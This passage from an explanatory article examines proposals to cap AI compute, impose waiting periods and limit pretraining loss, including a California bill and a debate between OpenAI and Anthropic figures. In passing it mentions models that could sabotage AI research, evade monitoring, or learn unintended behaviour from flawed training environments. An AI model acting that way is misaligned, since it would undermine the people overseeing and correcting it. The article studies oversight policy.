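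The third option would restrict the use of AI in AI research instead of limiting compute. Companies could use a model for this research only after a waiting period, perhaps nine months, from the end of its training. At the recent pace of progress, a model that old trails the best ones by about as much as a model trained with a tenth of their compute would. Lifland and colleagues hope the rule would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and delay the point at which a model could sabotage that research.

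Lifland and colleagues call all three options imperfect proxies for their real goal, lower risk. The fourth option would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and the government might require that risk to stay below 1 percent a month. A company that stayed at 1 percent for a year would have run a risk of about 11 percent. Five such companies would together have run a risk of about 45 percent, if their risks were independent. The 1 percent was only an example, but any such limit would be hard to defend in public. The estimates would also depend heavily on the assessors' opinions, just as half of the FSA's bank scores depended on its supervisors' opinions. Lifland and colleagues think the fourth option would be best if done well, but admit that it is more vulnerable to an incompetent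 or malicious government.

### How to audit a share

Two members of the same group have since described how a regulator could find out what a company's computers were doing. Under the plan that Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out, a company logs every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip, and who or what started it. For research jobs it also logs the code and data. AI tools and human reviewers then sort the jobs:

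capabilities share = chip-hours spent on capabilities ÷ all chip-hours

"Capabilities" covers any work that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes running experiments, preparing training data, training models, and using existing models to help with any of these.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company with no cap spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities. That seems to consist of 64 percent for research and 2 percent for serving customers whose conversations are later used in training. With a cap, the company spends 20 percent on capabilities and 51 percent on serving customers.

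Measuring research's share of a company's compute requires converting different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and the share depends on the conversion ratio. Suppose a company does its research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers on 300,000 H100s. If each new chip counts as two H100s, research uses 200,000 out of 500,000, or 40 percent. If it counts as 2.5, research uses 250,000 out of 550,000, or about 45 percent. A company could honestly use either ratio, because a new chip may be twice as fast at one task and three times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

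A company might publish its figures every two weeks, after an outside auditor had checked them. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. This is the check on unflagged cases that most of the older schemes lacked. If a tenth of the compute in that group really went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the misclassified projects. If it was only 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. (Somebody would still have to recognise the project from its description.)

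A company that reached the cap would have to move chips to other work or leave them idle. Penalties would come from the law under which the company publishes its figures. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish them first in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, and later in a document that carries real liability, such as their financial statements. They expect chief executives would investigate their own companies quite carefully before signing such a statement.

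Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because companies would have too much to gain from evading it. They argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for research might really be using 26 percent. That would be a serious breach of the rule, but the company would still be doing far less research than at 66 percent.

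### California's bill

California's November 2026 recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Within three weeks, state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act with Attorney General Rob Bonta, on Monday 7 December according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The official announcement, Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, is dated 4 December. It promises safeguards against "rapidly escalating AI capabilities" but does not mention compute.

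Focal News reports that the bill would cap the share of its computing power that a company may devote to recursive self-improvement. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, would review both limits every quarter. Companies would report each month how much compute went to safety and how much to capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, but did not name them. He said the cost of the evaluations was still being worked out.

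The bill would therefore combine a cap on shares with a waiting period, although Lifland and colleagues advise choosing only one of their two similar options.

What the cap covers would depend on how the final text defines self-improvement. If it copied the governor's phrase "without human input", a company could keep a few researchers involved and stay outside the cap. If it used Dean and Larsen's definition of capabilities, the cap would cover nearly all research that makes models better, whether people or AI systems did it.

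KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, introduced the same day, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium is in effect a cap of zero, so it would go much further than a share officials could adjust.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 to limit how well a model can predict text, regardless of how much compute it took to reach that level.

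As a model reads, it gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. If it gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3, or about 0.77. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.2 in this example. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Pretraining loss is the loss on unfamiliar text after the main training run but before reinforcement learning.

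Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that tracking a model's loss is key to understanding progress in AI. He expects important new abilities to appear when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. That milestone might be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

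Loss has one large advantage over a count of operations. If a developer finds a way to train a better model with the same compute, the loss normally falls while the count stays the same. For this reason, a commenter from the research group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thought loss was "directionally much better than just compute".

Pachocki also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same part of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and about 14 months at the new one, and OpenAI's latest models have already achieved part of that reduction. There is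 little test data, and the researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that but thinks it is possible.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in the post that disclosed the size of Anthropic's training runs. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them.

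The first is that it leaves out what a model learns in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's own index of overall capability:

| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far better.

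Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could adjust its training to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing. The figures can also mislead without any cheating. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss on each token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their models' losses per token are 1.00 and 0.76. Researchers can fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but each company also tests on its own private code. Until the companies agree on a common text, only the trends are comparable.

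The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks the risk of models acting against human intentions may be greater. Models trained this way learn by attempting tasks in practice environments, and they learn the wrong behaviour if an environment rewards it. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and, according to 凤凰网, says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Lorica (2026), summarising Kaplan's argument in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. They could then jump ahead once the limit rose.

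Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measurements would cover most of the gaps, but developers can only measure a finished model after training it. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Their companies compete, and each had reason to favour measurements that suited its own methods, although Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve.

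### The case for a cap

An agency can cap compute without anyone agreeing on which abilities are dangerous, because it needs only a way to measure how much is used. If it instead restricts models because they can help make weapons, it must define that ability, design a test for it and defend the result against the developer's lawyers.

A cap also covers abilities that nobody has foreseen and therefore nobody tests for. In his post, Pachocki expects transformative abilities soon but does not know what they will be, and he writes that "we may not be testing for them today". If the chief scientist of a leading developer can't say what to test for, a regulator probably can't either. This uncertainty also makes it hard to decide where to set the cap, but people who fear a catastrophe would rather set it too low than wait to find out.

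The argument that a cap would slow the development of better training methods depends on the cap's design. A cap on the total compute a company uses for capabilities work limits the experiments that lead to those methods, as well as the final run. A ceiling on each run hardly affects the experiments. Under a ceiling of 10^25 operations per run, a developer could carry out 1,000 experiments of 10^24 operations each, or 10^27 in total.

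Triage does not reliably protect against unforeseen abilities, because the extra duties end when an examination finds nothing dangerous, even if the examiners did not know what to look for. This is the best reason to prefer a cap, especially for anyone who thinks that missing one dangerous ability could cause irreversible harm.

### What the caps would miss

If a panel lowered a cap on training compute to keep up with better algorithms, it would ban training runs that were legal a month earlier. Developers would fight every reduction, but they have much less reason to fight a lower reporting threshold. Quarterly reviews like those in California's bill are faster than legislation, but if the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it falls by more than a third between reviews.

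All the designs need inspectors with good access, though to different things. To enforce a ceiling on runs, inspectors have to find every large cluster of chips and count its operations. The count is fairly objective once they have found the clusters, but a single hidden one could defeat the rule. To enforce a share, they also have to know each job's purpose, so they need the company's logs, its code and people who can understand both. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* uses the phrase "speed limits" for the bill's caps, but inspectors would need more access than police, who can measure a car's speed from the roadside.

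California is setting up some of the necessary institutions. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on two recent laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one that creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither law guarantees that there will be enough qualified people. The FSA's supervisors had access to HBOS but still accepted the bank's own estimates of its risk.

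Each cap would also give companies a reason to shift toward whatever it left out, as capital rules did for banks. A ceiling on training runs would favour smaller models that learn from larger ones, and longer reasoning after training. A limit on loss would favour reinforcement learning. Under a cap on shares, a company might classify research as something else or have it done on computers outside the count. Dean and Larsen warn that misclassification could happen without explicit deception, because a manager choosing between two plausible labels will tend to choose the convenient one. Banks seem to have underestimated default risks in much the same way.

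### Capping a company's share or total

Capping a company's total compute avoids several weaknesses of per-model thresholds. A company would gain nothing by splitting one large run into several small ones, because the cap applies to their sum. The cap would also count reinforcement learning, failed experiments, and the training of any larger model used to teach a smaller one. Efficiency gains would still erode the cap, but probably more slowly, because finding them takes experiments that the cap also limits. How much more slowly is a guess, since nobody has tried such a cap.

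A share cap also doesn't ban any particular model. A company could still train a large, harmless model, for medical research for example, by giving up a use of compute it valued less, so false alarms would do less harm.

A cap set as a share of a company's computing power grows with the company. Going from 66 to 20 percent initially cuts capabilities work to less than a third of its previous level. But if the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year, the pace forecast for the world's AI compute, the 20 percent would be as large as the old 66 percent after about ten months. Even the 5 percent left over in Lifland and colleagues' second option would catch up in under two years. A cap on total chip-hours would avoid this problem, but a single total for every company would restrict the largest companies most, while totals based on past use would reward those that had been expanding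 fastest.

The choice of companies matters as much as the percentage. In this invented example, a cap of 20 percent applies to two of three companies:

| | All chips | Share for capabilities | Chips for capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company under the cap | 1,000,000 | 20% | 200,000 |
| Smaller company under the cap | 300,000 | 20% | 60,000 |
| Smaller company outside the cap | 300,000 | 66% | 198,000 |

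The company outside the cap has almost as many chips for research as a company more than three times its size. If California covered only five laboratories, the sixth would have a strong reason to expand, and so would any laboratory abroad. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That would help as long as those companies remained behind.

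A cap on shares would slow a company's research, but it would not show regulators whether a particular model was dangerous or prevent the company from training it. If the large company in the table used all 200,000 of its chips for one training run, and they were H100s working at 35 percent of top speed, it could train a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 17 days.
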